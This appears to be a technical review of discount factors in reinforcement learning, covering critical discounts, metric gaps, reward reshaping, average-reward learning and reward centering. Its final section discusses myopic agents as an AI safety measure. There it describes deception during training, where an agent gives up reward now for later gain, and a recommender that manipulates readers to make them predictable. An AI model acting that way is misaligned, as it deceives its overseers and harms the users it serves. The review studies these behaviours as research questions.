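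Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, go through the proof that the ranking of policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The values of a fixed policy satisfy one linear equation per state, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero at every γ or zero at only finitely many. Since there are finitely many states and policies to compare, there is a last discount below 1 at which any two policies change places, and the ranking is fixed above it.

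The range of discounts therefore splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) also notes. The *critical discount*, or Blackwell discount factor, is the lowest value above which every optimal discounted policy is Blackwell optimal. In the three-state game it is √0.6, or about 0.77.

It is easy to mistake a lower discount for the critical one. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions:

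- Action 1 is worth 1 at every γ.
- Action 2 is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- Action 3 is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

Action 1 is best up to γ = 0.25, action 2 is best from there to 0.5, and action 1 is best again above 0.5. At γ = 0.75, action 3 ties with action 1, as both are worth 1. An algorithm run at that discount could return action 3, whose undiscounted total is only 8/9. The critical discount is therefore 0.75, even though action 1 is optimal from 0.5 onwards.

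They also prove that, given enough states, the ranking of two policies can reverse at each discount in any chosen list, so finding the same best policy at 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 doesn't rule out a higher critical discount.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) gives a simple task in which the critical discount can be arbitrarily close to 1. The agent can stay where it is and receive a small reward ε on every step, or walk H steps without reward to a place where it receives 1 on every step. Staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γᴴ/(1 − γ), so the agent stays whenever ε is greater than γᴴ, and the critical discount is the Hth root of ε.

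With ε = 0.01, the required γ is 0.955 for a walk of 100 steps, 0.9954 for 1,000 and 0.99954 for 10,000. An agent that has never reached the far end doesn't know how long the walk is or whether there is anything there, so it can't work out which γ it needs.

Denis points out that even knowing the critical discount wouldn't quite solve the problem, because the policies are nearly tied just above it. With a walk of 100 steps and γ = 0.96, setting off at once is worth 0.422, and waiting one more step first is worth 0.415. To make the right choice, a network would have to be accurate to within a few thousandths at the start, while the values at the far end are 25.

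A designer who knows all the rewards and transition probabilities can calculate a discount factor that is certain to be high enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik's formula uses the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of the probabilities. For the three-state game with an added end state, it gives a γ about 7 × 10⁻³⁶ below 1, which is an effective horizon of about 10³⁵ steps. The game lasts only three steps, and a γ of 0.77 is high enough.

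Later bounds are tighter. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gives the best so far, for two-player games that include ordinary one-agent tasks as a special case. There is a limit to how much these bounds can be improved, because some tasks need very long horizons. Allamigeon and colleagues cite examples with n states and random transitions in which the required horizon is of the order of 2^(n/3) steps, or about a million steps for 60 states.

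A longer horizon also requires more computation. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) note in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* that the number of iterations needed to solve a discounted game grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). None of the formulas can be applied to an Atari game, because nobody has a table of its states and transition probabilities.

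A discount factor below the critical value doesn't always lose much reward. An earlier bound on this loss used action variation and differences between state values. Lefebvre and Durand tighten it by counting only the states where the short-sighted policy and the optimal one disagree, so their bound is zero when the two policies are the same.

### A loop that seems to defeat every discount

*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the best discounted policy can miss the highest total reward however close γ gets to 1. Its example has two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂, and an end state. In s₁, the agent can stay or move to s₂, and either action gives a reward of −1. In s₂, it can move to the end state for a reward of −1 or return to s₁ for a reward of γ.

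Leaving as soon as possible from s₁ gives a total of −2. Going round the loop for ever loses 1 − γ points per lap, so the total falls without limit. But the discounted return of the loop is

−1 + γ × γ − γ² + γ³ × γ − γ⁴ + … = −1 + γ² − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁴ + … = −1

while leaving is worth −1 − γ. The loop is therefore the best discounted policy at every γ between 0 and 1, and it has the worst possible total. (The paper's text names the policy that leaves as the discounted optimum, but the figures in its table confirm that it is the loop.)

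Blackwell's theorem applies to any task with three states, provided the rewards stay fixed as γ changes. Here the reward for going back is γ itself, so each time the designer raises γ, the loop becomes more rewarding and the agent faces a slightly different task. The example therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

If we fix the reward for going back at 0.9, the loop is worth (0.9γ − 1)/(1 − γ²) from s₁:

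| γ | Loop, reward set to γ | Loop, reward fixed at 0.9 | Leave | Best policy with the fixed reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | −1 | −1 | −1.9 | loop |
| 0.95 | −1 | −1.49 | −1.95 | loop |
| 0.97 | −1 | −2.15 | −1.97 | leave |
| 0.99 | −1 | −5.48 | −1.99 | leave |

The agent leaves once γ + γ² exceeds 1.9, at about γ = 0.966. If the reward is 0.99 instead, the threshold rises to about 0.997. Each task of this kind has some γ below 1 that is high enough, but no single γ works for all of them, because the loss per lap can be arbitrarily small.

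Yin and colleagues support their claim with a bound on the loss in total reward. When the estimates are perfect, one term remains:

loss ≤ 2L√ξ (1 − γ)M

Here L is the length of the longest possible episode, M is a limit on the size of the values, and ξ (at least 1) measures how well the training data cover the situations the agent may meet. They conclude that raising γ can be ineffective in tasks with loops, where L is infinite. But an infinite upper bound doesn't rule out any loss, including zero. The loop with a fixed reward has an infinite L, but its loss is zero at every γ above 0.966.

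The bound can also be uninformative when L is finite. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, episodes last at most 1,000 steps, and γ = 0.99, so values can reach about 100. The bound is then at least 2 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 100 = 2,000 points, but no policy can fall more than 1,000 points short of the highest total reward.

### When the only reward comes at the goal

Many tasks give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. A policy's expected total reward is then its probability of success, however long success takes. Discounting makes time matter, because a success on step t is worth only γᵗ⁻¹.

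Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, show what this does near γ = 1. If a policy succeeds with probability p and takes L steps on average when it does, its discounted return is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the time to success matters only when choosing between policies that are equally likely to succeed. A Blackwell-optimal policy provably has the highest possible chance of success and, among the policies with that chance, the shortest average time to success.

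At a lower γ, reaching the goal quickly can matter more than reaching it reliably. One of their examples, given here with specific numbers, compares three policies. A quick gamble reaches the goal on step 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. A sure route always succeeds, on step 3 or step 4 with equal probability. A slower sure route also always succeeds, but takes until step 4 in 80% of cases.

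| γ | Quick gamble | Sure route | Slower sure route | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.745 | gamble |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.866 | sure route |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.975 | 0.972 | sure route |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | tie between the sure routes |

The agent gambles when γ is below about 0.932. In general, it prefers a gamble to a certain success that takes k steps longer if the gamble's chance of success is greater than γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, it would accept a 37% chance of success to save 100 steps.

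Ayoub and colleagues use this preference for speed to make language models reach an answer with less written reasoning. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and each token of reasoning (a word or part of a word) counts as a step. On several sets of mathematics problems, training with a discount substantially shortened the responses and kept accuracy at the level of training without one.

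Each problem has its own critical discount, so γ has to exceed the highest one to preserve accuracy on all of them. The discounted runs also got more attempts during training, to make up for their shorter responses, and this may have helped their accuracy.

### Changing the value of the ending

Raising γ does not always fix a metric gap. It makes task B worse, and in other tasks a deep network may become unstable before γ is high enough. Yin and colleagues therefore look for ways to change the rewards instead of γ. Their simplest method gives the end state a value other than zero.

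In the example with the loop, this value is 2/γ. Leaving from s₂ is then worth −1 + γ × 2/γ = 1, compared with 0 for going back, so the agent leaves. Every episode that ends gets the same bonus, so the order of their total rewards doesn't change.

The right end value depends on the task. Yin and colleagues prove that when every step gives the same reward r and nothing is random, the discounted return ranks policies exactly as the total does if the end value is below r/(1 − γ) for positive r, or above it for negative r. The usual end value of zero meets both conditions, so these tasks have no metric gap at any γ above 0.

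Experiments at γ = 0.99 tested the theorem with end-state values just on the wrong side of its threshold. In pole balancing, where each step earns 1 point, the end state was worth 100.1. An agent that learns a policy directly let the pole fall within ten steps, though it had balanced the pole for the full 500 when the end state was worth zero. In Acrobot, where each step costs 1 point, the agents never reached the goal when the end state was worth −100.1.

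A separate theorem covers tasks where all the rewards are positive but unequal. The test used a randomly generated task with ten states, where ordinary steps earned between 0.1 and 0.2 points and reaching the end state earned 20. With γ = 0.99 and an end value of zero, the agents ended their episodes too early. With the end value from the theorem, they continued for the full 500 steps.

This correction is rather crude, because the theorem's formula gives a penalty of more than 2,000 points for ending the episode in a task where the largest reward is 20. It also guarantees only that the agent avoids the end. If rewards are positive and episodes can last forever, every policy that never ends the episode has an infinite total. These policies all count as equally good under the theorem, even if one earns half as much per step as another. This task also has a critical discount. At γ = 0.998, staying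 alive is worth at least 0.1/0.002 = 50, so an agent with exact values would avoid the end without any penalty.

When all rewards are negative, the corresponding theorem is even weaker, guaranteeing only that the agent avoids the worst possible policy.

### Recalibrating rewards from past episodes

Yin and colleagues' second method changes the rewards in the agent's stored experience so that episodes with higher totals also have higher discounted returns. Suppose one episode has a total of 10 and a discounted return of 2, and another has a total of 6 and a discounted return of 5. The method swaps the two discounted returns by adding a small constant to every reward in the first episode and subtracting a small constant from every reward in the second. Among the better episodes, it also makes the discounted return rise by at least a set amount for each extra point of total reward.

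The experiments used simulated landing and walking tasks, with five runs per setting, and began changing the rewards halfway through training. At γ = 0.97, this improved scores on every task. On the landing tasks, raising γ to 0.99 without changing the rewards worked about as well.

The tests with episodes of up to 8,000 steps are stronger evidence for the method. In these tests, a corrected agent at γ = 0.99 finished with higher scores than uncorrected agents at 0.99 or 0.999, on both a two-legged walker and a humanoid robot. Yin and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to keeping the values small enough for the network to learn accurately, so it doesn't measure the metric gap alone.

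The method has a weakness in tasks with a lot of chance. Because the correction depends on the outcome of the whole episode, the same move in the same state can earn more in a lucky episode than in an unlucky one. The results are also somewhat sensitive to the minimum rise per point. On the continuous version of the landing task, one algorithm scored 218 with a minimum of 0.1 and 119 with 0.4, although the scores varied widely between runs.

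### Learning a new reward function

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, train a second network to produce rewards that make a short-horizon agent behave as if it were maximising total reward. They illustrate the problem with a choice between two paths. The left path gives 0.5 points twice, and the right path gives 0 and then 2. The left path's discounted value is 0.5 + 0.5γ and the right path's is 2γ, so the best discounted policy goes left when γ is below 1/3, even though the right path has the higher total.

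They prove that suitable rewards always exist when episodes have a fixed maximum length. One way to construct them is to add (1 − γ) times the best total still available after each step. At γ = 0.2, this changes the rewards in the example as follows:

| | First reward | Second reward | Discounted return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Right | 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 2 |

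The discounted returns now equal the original totals. The heuristic that Cheng and colleagues add to the reward works the same way, but uses a guess instead of the true future total. In both cases, a perfect correction requires knowing the answer to the original problem.

Another construction divides the reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discount. It doesn't require knowing the best policy, but later rewards become huge. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps into the episode would grow by a factor of about 23,000.

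At γ = 0, no new rewards can rank every pair of episodes correctly. Suppose two episodes start with the same step, and one then earns 2 points while the other loses 1. A third episode starts differently and earns 1 point, so it should rank between them. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the first step, so it values the first two episodes equally whatever the rewards are, and the third can't fall between them. New rewards can still lead the agent to the best policy if they favor the shared first step over the other one and also favor the right choice on the second step.

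The second network learns from pairs of recorded stretches of play. It adjusts its rewards so that the stretch with the higher total original reward also gets the higher discounted return. The agent trains on these learned rewards at the same time, but Tessler and Mannor evaluate it on the original ones.

The first analysis used a small grid where each step gives a reward of −1, except in a puddle on the way to the goal, where it gives −0.5. The critical discount is about 0.7. Below it, an agent with the original rewards stays in the puddle and gets a total of −11, although the best total is −6.5. The new rewards for low discounts mark the route to the goal clearly enough that even an agent with γ = 0 could follow it.

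They then trained TD3 to control the simulated hopper, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The table gives the average total reward over five runs:

| γ | Effective horizon | Original rewards | Learned rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 33 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.985 | 67 | 2,656 | 3,097 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
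| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1,474 | 1,331 |

The learned rewards helped most at discounts of 0.97 and 0.98, where they recovered much of what the agent had lost through its shorter horizon. At 0.99, the improvement of 215 points is no larger than the variation between runs. At 1, training was unstable and the learned rewards didn't help.

Some of the improvement at low discounts may come from the extra feedback that the learned rewards give the agent on each step, which makes learning easier even without closing a metric gap. And the second network compared stretches of at most 100 steps, so it never received the total of a full episode.

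The method needs no extra experience, but it takes much more computing time than ordinary TD3. Even with this extra computation, the average at γ = 0.98 was slightly below the agent's average with its original rewards at γ = 0.99. Tessler and Mannor recommend the method mainly when a low discount greatly hurts performance or when new experience is very expensive to collect.

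## Is the discount factor part of the goal or part of the method?

The metric gap measures how much total reward a discounted policy gives up, so it matters only if the designer wants to maximize total reward. The designer might prefer rewards sooner, or the real task might have a constant risk of ending that the training environment leaves out. If γ matches that preference or risk, the discounted return is the right measure.

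The main case for treating the discount as part of the goal comes from *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), which derives discounting from axioms about rational preference. On the other side, *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards* (Schwartz, 1993) argues that researchers neither want nor need discounting. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that in tasks that never end, the usual discounted objective isn't a well-defined goal.

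### Deriving a discount from preferences

Pitis considers preferences between *prospects*. A prospect is a state together with the policy that the agent will follow from there. Recorded episodes would be harder to compare, because an episode in which the agent narrowly escaped trouble doesn't show how it would have coped with that trouble. Pitis assumes that preferences between prospects don't depend on the time or on what happened earlier, and adds seven axioms:

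- Asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. They imply that every prospect has a number, its utility, and that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility.
- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions means that two policies are equally good in a state if they lead to exactly the same behaviour from there.
- Dynamic consistency means that if the agent prefers one plan to another for what follows an action, it still prefers that plan once it has taken the action.
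- Horizon continuity means that following a plan for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as following the original plan forever, as n grows.

To see where the discount comes from, take one state s and one action a. We can score each plan for the steps after a by its utility before the agent acts, or by its expected utility from the next state. Dynamic consistency requires both scores to rank all plans, and all gambles over plans, in the same order. Two expected-utility scales that agree on every gamble can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. So for any plan Π,

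U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

This is a Bellman equation in which the shift R is the reward and the positive factor Γ is the discount. But Γ can vary with the state and action. A fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven axioms, but the axioms don't require one.

Pitis's example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying on the high path is worth 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100. To complete the example with numbers that reproduce Pitis's results, suppose that:

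- From the middle path, jumping down at once is worth 80, and jumping after one more step is worth 70.
- From the high path, making both jumps at once is worth 70, and making them after one more step is worth 60.

With a fixed γ, the reward for a step on the middle path has to be 70 − 80γ. At γ = 0.9 this is −2, so staying there forever is worth −20. The reward for a step on the high path has to be 60 − 70γ, which is −3, so staying there forever is worth −30. The designer prefers the high path, but its discounted value is exactly 10 lower than the middle path's, whatever γ is. Separate discounts solve the problem, since a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 on the middle path, with a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 on the high path, fit all the numbers.

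Γ can exceed 1 for some actions. Meyer and Epstein had argued that it can't, because repeating such an action before any valuable outcome would make that outcome's utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that some repetitions are impossible. For instance, a chess program doesn't need a preference about playing the same opening move forever. However, horizon continuity still requires discounting in the long run.

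A fixed γ can nevertheless lead to the best behaviour. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis sets the rewards to

R(s, a) = U∗(s, a) − γE[U∗(s′)]

where U∗ is the utility of acting as well as possible from then on. The best discounted policy is then the one that the designer prefers most. On the cliff, the agent correctly jumps down to the low path, although the discounted values still rank staying high below staying in the middle. Pitis calls such errors potentially serious, because an agent may never find the best policy and may have to choose among imperfect ones.

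*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats this work as a reason to let the discount depend on the state and action. The work gives weaker support to the single γ of a deep Q-network. The axioms describe what a rational preference may look like, but they don't show that a particular designer has such a preference. At γ = 0.99, an Atari point 6.7 seconds away counts for 0.37 of a point now, but the researchers who chose that discount reported undiscounted game scores.

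### Averaging over the states a policy visits

Naik and colleagues are concerned with tasks that never end, such as routing internet packets or managing a warehouse's stock. The natural goal there, in their view, is the average reward per step. Let d(s) be the fraction of time that a policy spends in state s in the long run, and r(s) its expected reward there. The average reward is then

r̄ = Σ d(s) r(s)

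This assumes that the long-run fractions exist and don't depend on where the agent starts.

One might think that discounting gives a different goal, but that depends on how we combine the values of the states. Suppose we average a policy's discounted values V(s), giving each state the weight d(s), and call the result J. Each value satisfies V(s) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)]. Averaging both sides gives

J = Σ d(s) r(s) + γ Σ d(s) E[V(s′)]

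The sum on the left is r̄. In the sum on the right, the current state has the distribution d. The next state then has the distribution d too, because the long-run fractions stay the same from one step to the next. That sum is therefore J again, and

J = r̄ + γJ, so J = r̄/(1 − γ)

Every policy's score is its average reward multiplied by the same positive number. Changing γ changes only that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, Naik (2024) concludes that γ has no role in defining the problem. The same argument works for any discount weights with a finite sum, which excludes hyperbolic weights.

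Yet a Q-learning agent's choices clearly do depend on γ. An example from the 2019 paper shows how both can be true. At a fork, the agent goes left or right round a loop of five steps that leads back to the fork. The left loop gives 1 point on its first step, and the right loop gives 2 points on its last. With γ = 0.5:

| Policy | Value at the fork | Average value round its loop | Reward per step |
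| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always left | 1.03 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Always right | 0.13 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

As the proof requires, the averages are twice the rewards per step. Going right has the higher average because it takes the agent through states just before the 2 points, where the discounted value is high. But Q-learning compares the two actions at the fork, where those states are still far away, and goes left. It switches to the right only when 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.84. So γ affects which policy an agent finds if it acts greedily on Q-values. The averaging result shows only that this dependence is avoidable, because an algorithm that maximised J directly would go right at any γ.

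### When no policy is best in every state

An optimal discounted policy is usually defined as one whose value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's, so no averaging is needed. Such a policy always exists when policies are represented by a table. A neural network may be unable to represent it, and there may then be no best policy, by this definition, among those the network can represent.

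Consider a task with two states, X and Y, where each step leads to X or Y with equal probability. Action a gives 1 point in X and nothing in Y. Action b gives 2 points in Y and nothing in X. Suppose the network can't tell the states apart, so it has to act the same way in both. With γ = 0.5, the values are:

| Policy | Value in X | Value in Y | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a in X and b in Y | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
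| Always a | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always b | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The policy in the top row is best everywhere, but the network can't represent it. Of the two it can represent, "always a" is better in X and "always b" is better in Y. Choosing at random between the actions doesn't help, because a higher probability of a raises the value in X and lowers it in Y. So none of the available policies meets the definition. Averaging over the visited states selects "always b", but by the proof above this is just the policy with the highest average reward.

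Another way to rank the policies is by their expected return from a fixed distribution of starting states, the measure Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) use in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. This gives every policy one number, whether or not a network can represent the best policy. It also makes γ part of the goal. If every episode starts in X, "always a" has the higher discounted return when γ is below 2/3, and "always b" does when γ is above 2/3.

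Naik and colleagues considered this objective in 2019 and rejected it for tasks that never end. They argued that it gives too much weight to the beginning of the agent's life, when the agent may never see its starting states again. This is a good reason not to want the objective, but it doesn't make the objective ill-defined, so they overstate their result in the title. The objection is also weak for an Atari game, because every new game begins at the opening screen. Even there, a deep Q-network learns by reducing errors in its value estimates rather than by directly maximising the return from the starting states, and the network with the smallest errors may not have the best policy.

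### Discounted values with undiscounted updates

Many agents train a policy network, the *actor*, alongside a value network, the *critic*. The critic estimates how good each action was, and training makes the actor more likely to choose the better actions. If the goal is the discounted return from the start of an episode, the actor's update for step t should in theory have a weight of γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, the update for step 500 would have a weight of only 0.0066. In practice, designers usually leave this weight out but still discount the critic's values.

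This combination doesn't exactly match either goal. Zhang and colleagues cite Nota and Thomas's proof that the resulting update is not the gradient of any fixed objective. They then investigated why the update works so well by running PPO on simulated robots, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps, with 30 runs per setting.

Zhang and colleagues first took the undiscounted total as the goal and varied the critic's discount from 0.95 to 1. The best value was always below 1. Noise explains part of this, since a critic with γ = 1 has to predict the sum of many uncertain rewards. To separate noise from other causes, they replaced the discount with a sharp cut-off after H steps, which changes the horizon but doesn't shrink the noise in each target by a factor of γ. A horizon shorter than the full episode usually still worked best. But when the network always learned all horizons up to 1,024 steps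 and the actor used only one of them, the longest was almost always among the best. The short horizon had apparently helped by making useful features easier to learn. Here the discount is part of the method, because the designer wants the undiscounted total and gets more of it by training the critic with a discount.

Zhang and colleagues then took the discounted return as the goal and tested two robots with six discount factors each. In 8 of the 12 cases, the usual PPO, which omits the weight γᵗ, did better than a version that restored it, even though restoring it should help with this goal. They suspected that the later steps, to which γᵗ gives less weight, help the network learn features. To test this, they kept γᵗ but added a second policy output that learned from the later steps without choosing any actions. In 5 of those 8 cases, this version roughly matched the usual PPO by the end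 of training.

They also changed the task so that all rewards switched sign once γᵗ fell below 0.05, which happens after 299 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards that late barely affect the discounted return, so an agent pursuing that return should largely ignore them. The usual PPO, whose updates gave the late steps full weight, now did much worse than the version with the correct weights in 10 of 12 cases, even though the network received the time as an input.

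Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, explain what the usual update leaves out. For a fixed policy, the value at a high discount γ′ is the value at a lower discount γ plus a weighted sum of the low-discount values of the states that follow. When the episode ends and γ′ = 1, this becomes

total reward = V(s₀) + (1 − γ) E[V(s₁) + V(s₂) + …]

In the three-state game with γ = 0.5, always digging gives values of 2.5, 5 and 10 in A, B and C. The formula gives 2.5 + 0.5 × (5 + 10) = 10, the correct total.

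A change in the policy can raise this total by raising the low-discount values, or by taking the agent to states where those values are higher. Tang and colleagues prove that the usual update accounts for only the first effect. In A, the update uses values of 2.5 for digging and 6 for collecting, so it favours collecting. Digging is better because it leads to B and C, which is the effect the update leaves out. Giving every step the same weight therefore doesn't make the goal undiscounted if the critic still discounts.

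Their remedy approaches the long-horizon value in stages. Each stage multiplies the previous stage's correction at the next state by γ′ − γ, treats the result as a reward, and computes its discounted value at the lower discount γ. (The initial correction is V itself.) For digging in A, the estimate goes from 2.5 to 7.5 to 10, so a single stage is enough to make digging look better than collecting. In general, K stages leave an error of at most

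((γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ))^(K+1) × Rmax/(1 − γ′)

where Rmax is the largest possible reward. Going from 0.99 to 0.999, each stage cuts this bound by only 10%. More stages also add noise when the values are estimates.

Tang and colleagues tested one stage with PPO on simulated robots, with five runs per setting. Raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 alone generally made performance worse. Mixing in the corrected estimate generally improved performance, but they had to tune the mixture carefully, and the best weight on the corrected estimate was 0.01.

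### Q-learning without a discount

Schwartz's alternative, *R-learning*, aims at the average reward directly. It measures each reward relative to the average, which keeps the values finite without a discount. In early experiments it did much better than Q-learning on some simple tasks. A more recent version, differential Q-learning, uses these updates:

δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

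r̄ ← r̄ + βδ

Here r̄ is the current estimate of the average reward, and α and β are step sizes. Suppose the agent is going left at the fork, so r̄ = 0.2. A trip round the left loop earns 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0 relative to the average, and a trip round the right loop earns 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the agent switches to the right. No one has to choose a γ above 0.84.

r̄ should estimate the average reward of the policy the agent is learning, but the data may come from a different policy. A plain running average of the rewards would include the effects of random exploratory moves. According to *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026), R-learning updates r̄ only after actions that weren't exploratory. Differential Q-learning updates r̄ using δ instead of the raw reward. When the values are stored in a table, this gives the right average even if another policy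 gathers the data.

Removing γ also removes the guarantee that ordinary Q-learning converges, because a round of updates with γ = 1 may not bring two tables of guesses closer together. For example, adding the same number to every value leaves the TD error δ unchanged, so the equations have infinitely many solutions. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) points out that the first convergence proof for average-reward learning under a fixed policy relied on an assumption that fails even when the values are stored in a table.

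In a table, δ can be defined as the difference between target and estimate, or as the resulting change in the estimate divided by the step size, and the two are equal. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, show that they can differ in a neural network because one update changes many outputs. When they trained a deep Q-network on Breakout, the difference was larger for a network with 6.7 million weights than for one with 0.4 million. Ordinary deep Q-learning uses δ only to adjust the network, but average-reward methods also use it to update r̄. Rojas and Lee report that the choice of definition affects how well average-reward methods perform.

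Average reward is also a different goal from total reward per episode. Wan and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on two versions of a running task. In the episodic version, a fall ended the episode, so the robot received no further reward. In the continuing version, a fall subtracted 10 points and the robot started again. They ran both policies on the continuing task for 10,000 steps. With TD3, the policy from the continuing version averaged 7.9 points per step and fell about 112 times, while the policy from the episodic version averaged 5.7 and hardly ever fell. A designer who cares more about falls than the 10-point penalty reflects would prefer the episodic policy.

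### Keeping the discount and subtracting the average

Reward centering combines the two approaches. It uses the updates of differential Q-learning but keeps γ in front of the maximum:

δ = r − r̄ + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Subtracting an estimate r̄ of the average reward from each reward in the Q-learning update gives differential Q-learning when γ = 1 and ordinary Q-learning when r̄ is fixed at 0. For γ < 1, an error of k in r̄ shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), so even a rough estimate removes much of the shared constant that makes values so large when γ is close to 1.

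In their 2024 experiments, Naik and colleagues measured this on a queueing task, where the agent accepts or rejects jobs of different value as servers become free. The table shows the typical size of the highest learned value in the states visited near the end of training:

| γ | Without centering | With centering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 268 | 0.42 |
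| 0.999 | 1,434 | 0.51 |

With centering, performance kept improving up to γ = 1 for a wide range of settings. A deep Q-network showed a similar pattern when trained to hold a pendulum upright. Without centering, its performance rose with γ and then fell, but with centering it didn't fall.

Centering also makes it easier to change γ during training. Without centering, every value includes the common term, which changes with γ, so the network has to relearn them all. With centering, the learned values hardly change, and the agent can compute the new common term from r̄.

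On six Atari games converted into endless tasks, Wan and colleagues found that centering improved a deep Q-network's reward by 10.8% on average, measured relative to random play. Changes in individual games ranged from −2% to +26%. Each figure comes from ten runs and compares the best settings with and without centering. For the simulated humanoid, the improvement ranged from 13% with PPO to 110% with TD3.

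Wan and colleagues recommend still tuning γ, because centering doesn't remove all the harm from a very high value. They judged every agent by its average reward, which doesn't involve γ, so in their experiments γ is purely a setting of the method. The 2025 study *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* also centers rewards, using a plain running average, to train robots that aren't regularly returned to a starting position.

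Reward centering can't simply be added to tasks that end. If every step towards a goal gives a reward of −1, the average reward is also −1, and subtracting it makes every reward zero. All policies then look equally good, although the task was to reach the goal quickly.

In the 2025 language-model experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, the discount was part of the goal. They lowered γ from the value of 1 used in the comparison runs because they wanted shorter reasoning, and they would still have had that reason if the model could learn every value perfectly. Mnih and colleagues judged their Atari agent by its undiscounted score, so with a perfect learner they would have had no reason to keep γ at 0.99.

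## Does a short discount make an agent short-sighted?

When γ is 0, the deep Q-learning target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is just r, so the correct output for each action is its expected immediate reward. If the agent sees the full state, has accurate estimates and always takes the action with the highest estimate, it ignores all later consequences, and researchers call it *myopic*. In the three-state game, it collects the loose bricks for 6 points, and would do so even if breaking through the wall were worth 10 million.

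Only an agent with γ = 0 ignores all rewards beyond the immediate one. At γ = 0.1, a reward of 10 million two steps away is worth 100,000 now, so the agent would dig for it.

### Why anyone would want a myopic agent

Some AI safety researchers have wanted myopic agents because many of the behaviours they fear involve giving something up now for a later gain. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception during training as one of these behaviours. Its test case is a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 points in the next. Leaving the button alone stands for deception, since the agent gives up reward now for more later, and a safe agent would press it every time. A myopic agent that imitates a person would also never give that person a simple plan just to make the next day's imitation easier.

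A more ordinary worry is that a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks might change its readers to make them easier to predict, rather than get better at predicting them. Changing readers improves its score only later, so a myopic system should have no incentive to do it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether setting γ to 0 is enough to remove this kind of incentive.

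### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, the other player is the agent itself one step earlier:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

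Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next one. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. With exact values, cooperating is better when γ is above 0.5 and defecting is better below 0.5, so an agent with γ = 0 should defect.

The agent in the experiment received no observations, so it couldn't tell what it had done on the last step. It estimated the value of each action as the average of the rewards that followed that action, and it acted at random on one step in ten. In 3 of 5 runs, it continued to cooperate on about 80–90% of steps.

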